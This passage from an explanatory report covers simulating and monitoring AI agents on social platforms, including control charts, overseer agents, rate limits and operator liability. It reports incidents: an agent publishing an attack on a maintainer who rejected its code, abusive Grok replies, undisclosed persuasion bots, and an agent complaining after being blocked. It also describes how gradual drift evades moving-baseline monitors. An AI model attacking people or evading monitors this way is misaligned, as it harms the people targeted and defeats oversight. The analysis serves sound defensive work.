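With m = 6, the ratio is 1.2, so each round is larger than the last. After ten rounds there are about 6 new hostile posts per round, and after twenty about 38. The expected total grows without limit, though in practice growth stops when people leave or a moderator locks the thread. As in the formula for two quarrelling parties, the threshold is a ratio of 1, but a crowd can cross it even if each member rarely posts a hostile reply.

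Small changes have large effects near the threshold. Raising m from 4 to 4.5 doubles the expected total to 10, and raising it to 4.9 brings the total to 50. Many platform settings affect m or q.

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Showing each post to more accounts | Raises m |
| Ranking posts by their number of replies | Raises m for posts that already attract arguments |
| Limiting how often an account can reply | Lowers m |
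| Telling agents to match the tone of a thread | Raises q in hostile threads |
| Requiring approval before an agent posts | Lowers q if operators reject hostile drafts |
| Removing hostile replies before anyone sees them | Lowers q |
| Delaying every post by an hour | Changes neither directly, but slows each round |

With m = 6, a filter that catches a third of hostile replies brings the ratio back down from 1.2 to 0.8.

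Agents can make a platform more hostile even if they are more polite than its human users. Suppose people write four replies to each hostile post and 20% are hostile, as before. Agents then join and write another five replies, of which 5% are hostile. They add 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 to the ratio of hostile replies to hostile posts, which rises from 0.8 to 1.05. The share of replies that are hostile falls from 20% to under 12%, so a platform that monitored only the average tone would see an improvement. This assumes that a hostile post from an agent draws as many replies as one from a person.

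These figures are averages, and individual threads vary. If every hostile post draws exactly six replies, each with a 20% chance of being hostile, the hostility still dies out by itself in about 63% of threads. A researcher who ran this model once would probably see it die out and might wrongly conclude that the setting was safe.

### When language models play the actors

A generative simulation replaces the rules with prompts. At each step, the program sends a language model an actor's persona, some stored memories, the posts in its feed and a list of permitted actions. The output gives the chosen action and the text of any reply. The researcher no longer has to guess q, because it depends on what the model writes. The wording of a post can also affect the response.

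A platform can simulate an AI agent closely by running the same model with the same persona file that the operator will use. Simulations of people are less reliable. The way a maintainer rejects an agent's code may affect whether the agent attacks them, and a language model playing the maintainer may reject the code more politely than a tired volunteer would.

Cost is another problem. Larooij and Törnberg consider a simulation of 100 actors that each have 10 interactions per step over 100 steps. This takes 100,000 calls to the model, which would have cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. Testing ten values of each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. With the more capable GPT-4.1, each run costs $100. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that the whole test would then cost half a million dollars, but 1,000 runs at $100 each would cost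 $100,000.

Some researchers save money by using language models only for the most important actors and rules for the rest. According to *ABSClaw* (2026), a system called Light Society has simulated more than a billion actors by combining full language models with smaller models that imitate them.

### A simulated network with moderators

In *MOSAIC*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) simulated a network similar to X to compare ways of moderating false news. They first surveyed 204 people about their age, politics, hobbies, friendships and important life events, and turned each person's answers into a persona for GPT-4o. The people and their simulated counterparts then reacted to the same 30 posts, three of them false.

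| Average per post | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 5.74 | 3.57 |
| Shares | 1.64 | 0.84 |
| Comments | 3.23 | 5.10 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the simulated users closely mirrored people, because the differences in likes and comments were not statistically significant. The difference in shares was significant (p = 0.04), although a figure caption states that none were. But the simulated users wrote 58% more comments than people did, which is a large difference even if it is not statistically significant. If they also wrote 58% more replies to hostile posts, m in the earlier example would rise from 4 to 6.3 and the ratio from 0.8 to 1.26. The simulation would predict runaway quarrels on a platform where they die out. The comparison also used a fixed set of posts, so it did not test how people respond to each other over time.

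The moderation experiments started with 50 actors, ran for 40 steps and used three models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one setting, nobody checked the news. In another, users could add notes to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. In a third, a separate language model checked posts and removed those it classed as false with high confidence. A fourth combined user notes with the model's checks.

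In the simulation, false news did not spread faster than true news in any setting, even without moderation, although studies of real social networks have found that it does. Liu and colleagues suggest that the simulated users avoided doubtful claims partly because developers train commercial models to be safe and helpful. The same training could make simulated users too polite, and a simulation of quarrels would then underestimate q.

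Liu and colleagues also report that moderation increased engagement with true news and suppressed false news, but their counts support the first claim better. Engagement with true posts rose in all 11 moderated runs, but engagement with false posts also rose in eight of them. With GPT-4o, for example, false posts received 12 likes, shares and comments without moderation and 249 with both methods combined. False posts' share of all engagement rose in about half the runs. User notes were the only method that lowered this share with all three models.

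It is also unclear why engagement rose. In the Claude run with only a fact-checker, engagement with true posts was 12 times the unmoderated level even though the checker caught no false posts, so removing false news can't explain the increase. The cause might be prompts that told the actors to watch for false content. The difference might also be chance, since the published counts don't show how much repeated runs varied.

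### Assigned hostility

*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) describes a University of Southern California simulation with 50 accounts. Ten were assigned to promote a fictitious political candidate, and the other 40 were ordinary users. The ten coordinated almost as much when told who their teammates were as when allowed to hold strategy sessions.

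These agents found their own tactics, but the researchers gave them the goal, so the study concerns deliberate influence campaigns. To simulate unintended conflict, researchers would have to give all 50 accounts harmless tasks and check whether hostility still developed.

### Why lifelike actors may be inaccurate

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 generative simulations of human behaviour. They assessed the studies for *operational validity*, which requires a model's output to be accurate enough for its intended purpose. Subjective judgements, such as whether the actors seemed believable, were the main test in 22 studies and the only test in 15 of those. Some studies used another language model as the judge. Most ran their simulation only once. One person classified all the papers, so other reviewers might count a few differently.

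Even objective tests often measured the wrong thing. Some researchers studying a feed's effects checked whether the simulated posts had a realistic style. For a simulation of quarrels, the useful test is whether simulated users reply and are hostile as often as people are. Larooij and Törnberg also warn that a simulation may produce a familiar pattern, such as an echo chamber, only because the model's training data included papers about it.

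Simulated users also tend to be too similar. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites research in which language-model actors converged towards an "average persona". This can hide a conflict even when the averages are right. Suppose ten people see each hostile post. Nine of them write 0.3 replies each on average, 10% of which are hostile, and the tenth writes three replies, 30% of which are hostile. Each hostile post then leads to 9 × 0.3 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.17 hostile replies on average, so quarrels grow. Ten copies of the average person would each write 0.57 replies, 12% of them hostile, for a total of only 0.68 hostile replies, so quarrels would die out in the simulation.

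Simulation results can also depend on details that should make no difference. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of simulated players play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. All the players had the same persona, a strategic person who wants the highest payoff, but some received it as a paragraph and others as a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, players with the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2, so a researcher who used only DeepSeek would have missed the problem.

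Ye also led the University of Southern California simulation. She and her colleagues treat only some of these changes as faults. A result that depends on who follows whom may hold only for certain networks, while one that depends on the layout of a prompt reflects the simulation more than it reflects people.

### Replies to the critique

Larooij and Törnberg softened their critique of generative simulations between versions. The first version, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), claimed that no one had adequately tested how sensitive any existing generative simulation was to different settings. The published version describes this failure as widespread and reports that about half the studies made some objective comparison to outside evidence. It still concludes that these simulations seem to provide neither theoretical insights nor empirical findings,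 but suggests using them to explore ideas early in a project.

Supporters of these simulations recommend something similar. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) lists five problems, including too little diversity and a tendency to please the user, and considers all of them tractable. For now, it recommends using simulations cautiously in exploratory work such as pilot studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false alarm. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much more these simulations could do.

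Other papers have answered particular criticisms. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) concede that training data may spoil some experiments but argue that groups of language models can still develop new patterns. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) compares a model's comments with what particular users actually wrote, which is a stricter test than judging whether the comments are plausible.

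*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) simulated a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit, and compared the simulation with the original. It ran 30 independent simulations of 30 days each, with users joining and leaving at realistic rates, so its findings don't depend on a single run. But each simulated user's persona included a preset tendency towards toxicity. Such a simulation can show how hostility spreads, but not whether it would have arisen without that setting.

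Lifelike actors may not be enough to make a simulation valid. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) argues that researchers often confuse the two. *Too Human to Model* (2025) argues that lifelike actors make it harder to trace what caused a result, even if researchers solve the technical problems. It recommends using such actors in other areas, such as the study of how people interact with AI. In *Beyond Black-Box Agents*, Tang and Törnberg explore using language models as assistants outside the simulation instead of as actors, so that the actors' decisions don't come from a model whose workings nobody can inspect.

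The critique applies most strongly to simulated people. It applies less to the AI agents in a platform test, because the platform can use the actual agents. The platform could rely less on simulated people by testing those agents on real rejections and insults from its records.

### What a platform can learn

Simulation is most useful for comparing designs, because an error that affects two designs equally may leave their ranking unchanged even if both predicted numbers are wrong. When Ye and colleagues simulated 100 actors with fixed opinions on AI regulation, doubling the feed from five to ten posts raised the weighted share of interactions between like-minded actors from 54.2% to 56.8%. A platform worried about echo chambers could take this as a reason to test feed size, but before acting on the result, it should check that the direction stays the same with other models and prompts. In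 *MOSAIC*, using only a fact-checker raised false news's share of engagement when the simulation ran on GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, but lowered it with Claude.

Simulation can also find thresholds. In the polite-agent example, the ratio reaches 1 when agents write four replies to each hostile post, so the platform should cap their replies well below four per post. To find the threshold on a real site, the platform must measure m and q there, separately for people and agents.

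Forecasting a rate of incidents is much harder. Suppose a platform expects 1,000 quarrels to start each day and its simulation gives a ratio of 0.8, for a total of 5,000 hostile posts. If the true ratio is 10% lower, the total is about 3,600, and if it is 10% higher, about 8,300. The 1,000 is also an assumption, because it depends on how many agents operators deploy, what instructions they write and how often users refuse the agents' requests, and the platform can't learn these from a simulation. Rare attacks like the one on Shambaugh are even harder to forecast, because a persona that leads to one attack in 10,000 rejections would probably cause none in a few hundred simulated rejections.

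A platform can test a simulation by checking whether it reproduces the effects of a change the platform has already made. A simulation of Moltbook, for example, should show agents responding to rate limits sooner than to advice, as the real agents did. If it didn't, Moltbook would have little reason to trust the simulation's predictions about the next change.

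## Monitoring live platforms and stopping agents

Simulation can't reliably predict how often agents will come into conflict with users, so a platform also has to monitor its live accounts. It needs to know which accounts are agents, measure conflict, notice when it rises, intervene, and find out who is responsible.

### Knowing which accounts are agents

X's *Developer Agreement* requires an automated account to display an "Automated" label, name its operator in its profile and link to an account that a person manages. X's *About automated account labels* explains that the label shows users that no human runs the account. Reddit announced a similar system on 25 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Permitted bots carry an "App" label, and Social Media Today reports that bots without one face restrictions and possible bans.

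GitHub allows machine accounts, which perform only automated tasks. Under its terms of April 2026, a human must create each one, supply a valid email address and take responsibility for what it does. Individuals with free accounts don't have to give their real names. English Wikipedia requires bots to use marked accounts.

A label would not have helped Shambaugh, who knew he was dealing with an agent. Labels address deception. If the comments on r/changemyview had been labeled, members would have known from the first one that a machine was arguing with them. But labels depend largely on operators' willingness to follow rules, and the Zurich researchers were already breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed bots. Reddit may also ask the operator of a suspicious account to confirm that a person is behind it, but if the check establishes nothing more, the researchers could have passed it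 themselves.

Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that Reddit plans to verify users without asking for their real-world identity. This protects anonymous users, but it gives someone attacked by an agent no way to find the agent's operator. Labeling agents as bots can also make useful ones less effective, since people in the prisoner's dilemma experiment cooperated less with partners they believed were bots.

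An *agent identifier* would go further. This is a code that stays with an agent across accounts and sites and can be traced to its operator. With one, Wikipedia's administrators could have contacted Bryan Jacobs privately, without the public questioning that led TomWikiAssist to complain. They could also have seen that the Wikipedia account, the blog and the Moltbook account belonged to the same agent.

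Identifiers that link agents to their operators take away the operators' anonymity. Someone who uses an agent to publish evidence of official corruption has good reason to stay unnamed. A registry could keep names private and release them only after a serious complaint, but operators would then have to trust the registry. Identifiers also work only if an agent remains the same agent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) points out that developers can copy, alter or restart agents at almost no cost, and so escape a bad record.

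### Watching accounts and watching interactions

The simplest way to measure conflict is to count each account's hostile posts and the complaints against it. This immediately identifies the account responsible, and it would have worked for Grok, which posted a lot of abuse from one account. It would have missed the dispute between Mathbot and FrescoBot, because each bot was making an ordinary correction every month or two. That conflict is visible only in a record that links one bot's edit to the other's.

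A wiki could count only the reverts that meet Geiger and Halfaker's criteria for a likely conflict. Addbot's mass removal of links would then not set off an alarm.

In the matplotlib case, an attack followed a refusal within hours, and that sequence was more informative than any count. GitHub could flag any post in which an automated account names a person who has just refused it. Because this rule would also flag fair complaints, GitHub should review flagged posts rather than delete them automatically. The rule works only if the platform hosts both the refusal and the post, as GitHub did when MJ Rathbun published its blog there. TomWikiAssist's blog was outside Wikipedia, so the rule would not have covered it.

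*An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023) proposes searching a company's logs for several agents converging on one target, another pattern that account-level monitoring misses. The framework covers social networks and video games that use *nudges*, design features that steer people's choices without forbidding any of them. Auditors would also ask how many agents can act at the same time. According to the framework, a high level of interaction between agents can produce adversarial conflicts.

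An average can hide this convergence. If ten agents each send one message a day to a group of ten children, the average is one message per child, even if a single child receives all ten. A platform should also track the largest number of messages that any one person receives. On Social.AI, this count would have identified the users who were getting replies from dozens of followers, but it would not have shown which users minded the replies.

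The audit would also cover how often a company looks for anomalies and whether it can detect ones that nobody predicted. Social networks sometimes have to collect a minimum amount of data to recognise an anomaly, and an ethics committee would have to justify the resulting delay. The framework sets no pass marks and still needs testing in practice.

### How a control chart raises an alarm

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 replies on a platform are normally hostile, and that the platform checks a random sample of 1,000 replies each week. The count will vary by chance even if nothing changes. Its standard deviation is

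√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

A control chart often places its limits three standard deviations from the average, which for an average count of 20 means about 7 and 33. If the true rate stays at 20, the count will exceed the upper limit by chance about once in eight years.

Now suppose hostility rises by 10% a week. The platform can keep the original baseline of 20 or reset it each week to the latest rate.

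| Week | Expected hostile replies | Upper limit, fixed baseline | Upper limit, baseline reset weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 24.2 | 33.3 | 35.9 |
| 3 | 26.6 | 33.3 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 29.3 | 33.3 | 41.9 |
| 5 | 32.2 | 33.3 | 45.3 |
| 6 | 35.4 | 33.3 | 49.0 |

With a fixed baseline, the expected count crosses the limit in week six, but because of random variation there is a 59% probability that the alarm goes off by the end of week five. If the baseline is reset every week, the limit rises faster than the count, and the expected count would not cross it until about 33 weeks after the rise began, when nearly half of all replies would be hostile. Random variation would set off some alarms before then, but each would look like a one-week blip because the next baseline would already include the higher rate.

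With a larger sample of 100,000 replies a week, the standard deviation falls to 0.44 per 1,000, and either chart should detect a 10% rise in the first week. The chart with weekly resets can still miss a slower rise. At 2% a week, hostility could increase ninefold over about two years before that chart would be expected to detect it.

The sample also has to be random. Suppose the platform instead takes 1,000 consecutive replies, and each quarrel contains five hostile replies. The average is still 20, but the standard deviation is now about 10, and the count exceeds 33 by chance about one week in nine. Even with random samples, a site that keeps a separate chart for each of 1,000 communities should expect two or three false alarms a week.

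### When normal behaviour keeps changing

Normal behaviour on a platform also changes for good reasons, so a fixed baseline is less clearly better than it looks in the example. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated groups of language-model agents that learned by asking each other questions. The correct answers to some questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. The researchers reduced all the agents' answers to a single number at each step and plotted it on a control chart.

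A chart with a fixed baseline kept raising false alarms as the agents learned. A baseline that moved with recent data avoided most of these alarms and still caught an agent that suddenly began to give planted answers. When an agent made the same change gradually, the chart's limits moved too, and it mostly missed the change. The other agents' accuracy declined and stayed low.

Helm and colleagues prove that a slow enough change can evade this kind of moving baseline, under assumptions that they admit don't fully hold even in their own simulation. They also conjecture, more broadly, that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and catch every adversary.

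The theorem concerns an attacker who paces an attack to avoid detection. An agent that becomes more combative by rewriting its persona file has no reason to do so slowly, so a moving baseline may detect the change. But if many agents drift a little each week, the result could look just like a slow attack.

A CUSUM chart adds up small excesses over time instead of judging each week separately. In the earlier example, the platform could subtract 22 from each week's count (the baseline of 20 plus an allowance of 2) and keep a running total that never falls below zero. The expected totals for the first five weeks would be 0, 2.2, 6.8, 14.1 and 24.3. With the alarm set at 22, it would go off in week five, one week before the ordinary chart's. Helm and colleagues note that the platform faces the same choice of baseline with CUSUM. They suggest running it alongside an ordinary moving chart, because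 one may catch a slow change that the other misses.

A platform could also keep the baseline fixed until a person finds a legitimate reason to change it. For example, when Wikipedia's language links moved to Wikidata, an editor could have read Addbot's approval and reset the baseline. This takes some of the reviewer's time, but it prevents a rise in hostility from automatically becoming part of the baseline.

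The method that Helm and colleagues tested requires questioning each agent, but a social network can usually only read what agents post. An alarm about the whole group also doesn't identify which agent is responsible.

### Human reviewers and overseer agents

Someone has to investigate an alarm. Idowu and colleagues describe *overseer agents*, which watch other agents' messages and actions and have no stake in those agents' tasks. An overseer can slow an agent down or pass a case to a human reviewer. They recommend matching the response to the strength of the evidence: closer observation for a weak signal, an audit and limits on communication for a stronger one, and a penalty only for a high-confidence finding.

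Overseers should not suspend accounts without human review, because most of their flags can be wrong even if they rarely misjudge a comment. Suppose agents post a million comments a day, of which 100 are attacks on users. An overseer that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other comments will flag 90 attacks and 9,999 harmless comments, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flag would need about 168 hours to check one day's flags. The overseer would still reduce the number of comments people have to read from a million to about 10,000.

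Overseers also have weaknesses. Agents can learn which behaviour triggers a penalty and avoid it, so Idowu and colleagues recommend adding random audits. An overseer may also have the same blind spots as the agents it watches, especially if both run on the same model. An overseer built on Claude might stop working when it reached a page containing the refusal string that people pasted around MJ Rathbun's posts.

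The paper surveys measures against collusion, some of which don't suit conflict. For example, it suggests restricting communication so that agents cannot coordinate in secret, but Wikipedia's bots fought without communicating. Rate limits, human review and the power to shut an agent down are useful against both collusion and conflict.

### Ways to intervene

Rate limits work best against repetition. A limit of one revert per bot per page each day would have cut the number of reverts between AnomieBOT and CyberBot II on one Wikipedia article from 41 over four days to about eight. The same limit would have kept ClueBot NG from reverting repeated vandalism on a page, so platforms need exceptions for urgent work. A rate limit would have done little to protect Shambaugh, because a single post was enough to harm him.

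X also restricts whom an automated account may reply to. PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026) reports that since February 2026, X's programming interface has blocked automated replies unless the original author has mentioned or quoted the account. X's *Automation rules* limit bots to one reply per interaction and require them to let people opt out. These rules protect strangers from unwanted replies, but they also silence a bot that corrects dangerous medical advice without being asked. They would not have prevented Grok's abusive replies in July 2025, because users had invited Grok to reply. X forbids bots that operate its website directly, but it can suspend them only after detecting them.

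*Prior approval* requires an operator to get permission before an agent starts. X requires it in writing for AI reply bots, and Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group requires it for each task. TomWikiAssist would never have edited if Jacobs had applied and waited for an answer. On Wikipedia, volunteers have to review the applications, rather than the organisations behind the site. Wikimedia's Australian arm told Information Age that it neither develops nor enforces editorial policies (*Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*). Approval also works less well for AI agents than for ordinary bots, because an agent can rewrite its persona file the day after getting approval.

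Strict rules can also exclude agents that would do useful work. Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, said in a June 2026 interview that he would not let AI edit articles directly (AFP, *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*). But he thought agents might alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. If agents only sent alerts, people would still decide on each edit and would have no agent edits to reject.

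*Human-in-the-loop* rules require a person to approve an agent's actions. If MJ Rathbun's operator had been required to approve each post and had refused this one, the attack would not have appeared. But reading 100 drafts a day at 30 seconds each would take 50 minutes, and a busy operator might soon approve them all unread. Such a rule can also start a dispute, as matplotlib's did when Shambaugh applied it.

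GitHub now also lets maintainers restrict pull requests to existing collaborators or switch them off, IT Brief UK reports. Either setting would have blocked MJ Rathbun's proposal before anyone had to reject it, and both save volunteers from reviewing work that took the sender no time. But they also turn away human newcomers, including those who would have become regular contributors. A project that has time to review outside submissions would do better to restrict only machine accounts, although some agents would then pose as people.

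*Suspension* comes after harm has begun, but it is often the quickest way to limit that harm. Idowu and colleagues distinguish between limiting an agent's contacts, removing it temporarily and banning it permanently. Wikipedia's response to TomWikiAssist escalated in a similar way. If Wikipedia had closed the agent's talk page when it blocked its edits, the agent could not have complained there, though it could still have written about the dispute on its blog. The same practice would also keep a person wrongly identified as a bot from appealing.

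### Agents on private computers

Suspending an agent's account does not stop the program itself. Shambaugh observed that no central body can shut down OpenClaw agents, which raises the question of whether any such body should have that power.

Without a central switch, an agent such as MJ Rathbun can stay active while its victim searches for its anonymous operator. Idowu and colleagues recommend that humans be able to freeze a system or suspend particular agents after a serious alert, before a feedback loop gets out of control. This is practical in a marketplace with one owner, but for agents running on many people's private computers, somebody would have to build the switch into the software.

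The argument against such a switch is that whoever controlled it could also use it on harmless agents, by mistake or under pressure from a government. An attacker who gained control of it could disable every agent at once. Many people also run an agent at home to keep their files and messages away from large companies, and they would not want an outsider to control it. And because OpenClaw is open source, the operators of the agents that cause the most trouble could remove the switch.

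A company can also stop an agent that runs on its model by cancelling the operator's access. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so all of them would have had to act. An agent running on a downloaded model cannot be stopped this way, but it still needs accounts to reach strangers. Platforms could share lists of suspended agents, which would have made it harder for TomWikiAssist to continue its dispute on Moltbook. This would require a reliable way to identify agents, and one platform's mistake could shut a harmless agent out of many sites.

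Shambaugh is therefore right about the program, but platforms and model companies can still limit the harm it does. A central switch would add the most protection against an agent that runs on a downloaded model and publishes on its operator's own website, but that operator is among the most able to remove the switch.

### Holding the operator responsible

An operator's reasons for supervising an agent matter more if nobody else can stop it. GitHub's terms make the owner of a machine account ultimately responsible for its actions, even if several people direct it. X likewise holds account holders responsible for the applications they connect. These terms establish who is responsible to the platform, but they don't by themselves compensate people harmed by an agent.

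Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on agency law, which applies when one party acts on behalf of another. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The instruction does not specify which methods the agent may use, when it must ask for consent or whether it may delegate to other agents. MJ Rathbun's operator left a similar gap by telling the agent to blog about its dealings on GitHub without saying what it could publish about the people there. If an employee with the same instructions had written the post, a court might well treat it as part of the job and hold the employer liable. It is less clear how far that reasoning applies to a program, which cannot agree to act for anyone.

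Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will be enough for agents that act at superhuman speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and assign liability. Liability depends on visibility because a victim can't sue an operator nobody can identify.

The risk of a lawsuit might not have prevented MJ Rathbun's first post, since the operator says it appeared without their knowledge. But it would have given them a strong reason to shut the agent down when they learned of the attack, instead of telling it to act more professionally. Liability would probably have changed little for TomWikiAssist, because Jacobs accepted responsibility and the main harm was lost volunteer time, for which courts rarely award damages. Liability is also a greater burden for a hobbyist who runs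 a helpful bug-fixing agent than for a company that can buy insurance, so it could deter careful operators as well as careless ones.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses the problem through disclosure. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The act set this duty to apply from 2 August 2026, with no exemption for open-source software. Those who use AI to produce text that informs the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that they used AI, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

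The duty to tell users they are dealing with AI targets the kind of deception that took place on r/changemyview, though the Zurich researchers worked outside the EU and finished before the duty began. It would not have protected Shambaugh. It is also harder to apply to home-built agents, because it falls on the provider, and it isn't obvious who the provider is when someone assembles an agent from OpenClaw and a company's model. The act's duties for those who use AI don't cover personal, non-professional activity, so a hobbyist may be exempt from them.

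Operator liability is least useful when harm comes from the combined actions of many agents. If several hundred people's assistants together reserve every table in town, no operator has done much harm alone, and a court could not easily say whose reservation left a particular diner without a table. Idowu and colleagues warn that penalties may be arbitrary when nobody can attribute an outcome to a particular agent. The booking site is better placed to act, for example by limiting each customer to one reservation per evening.
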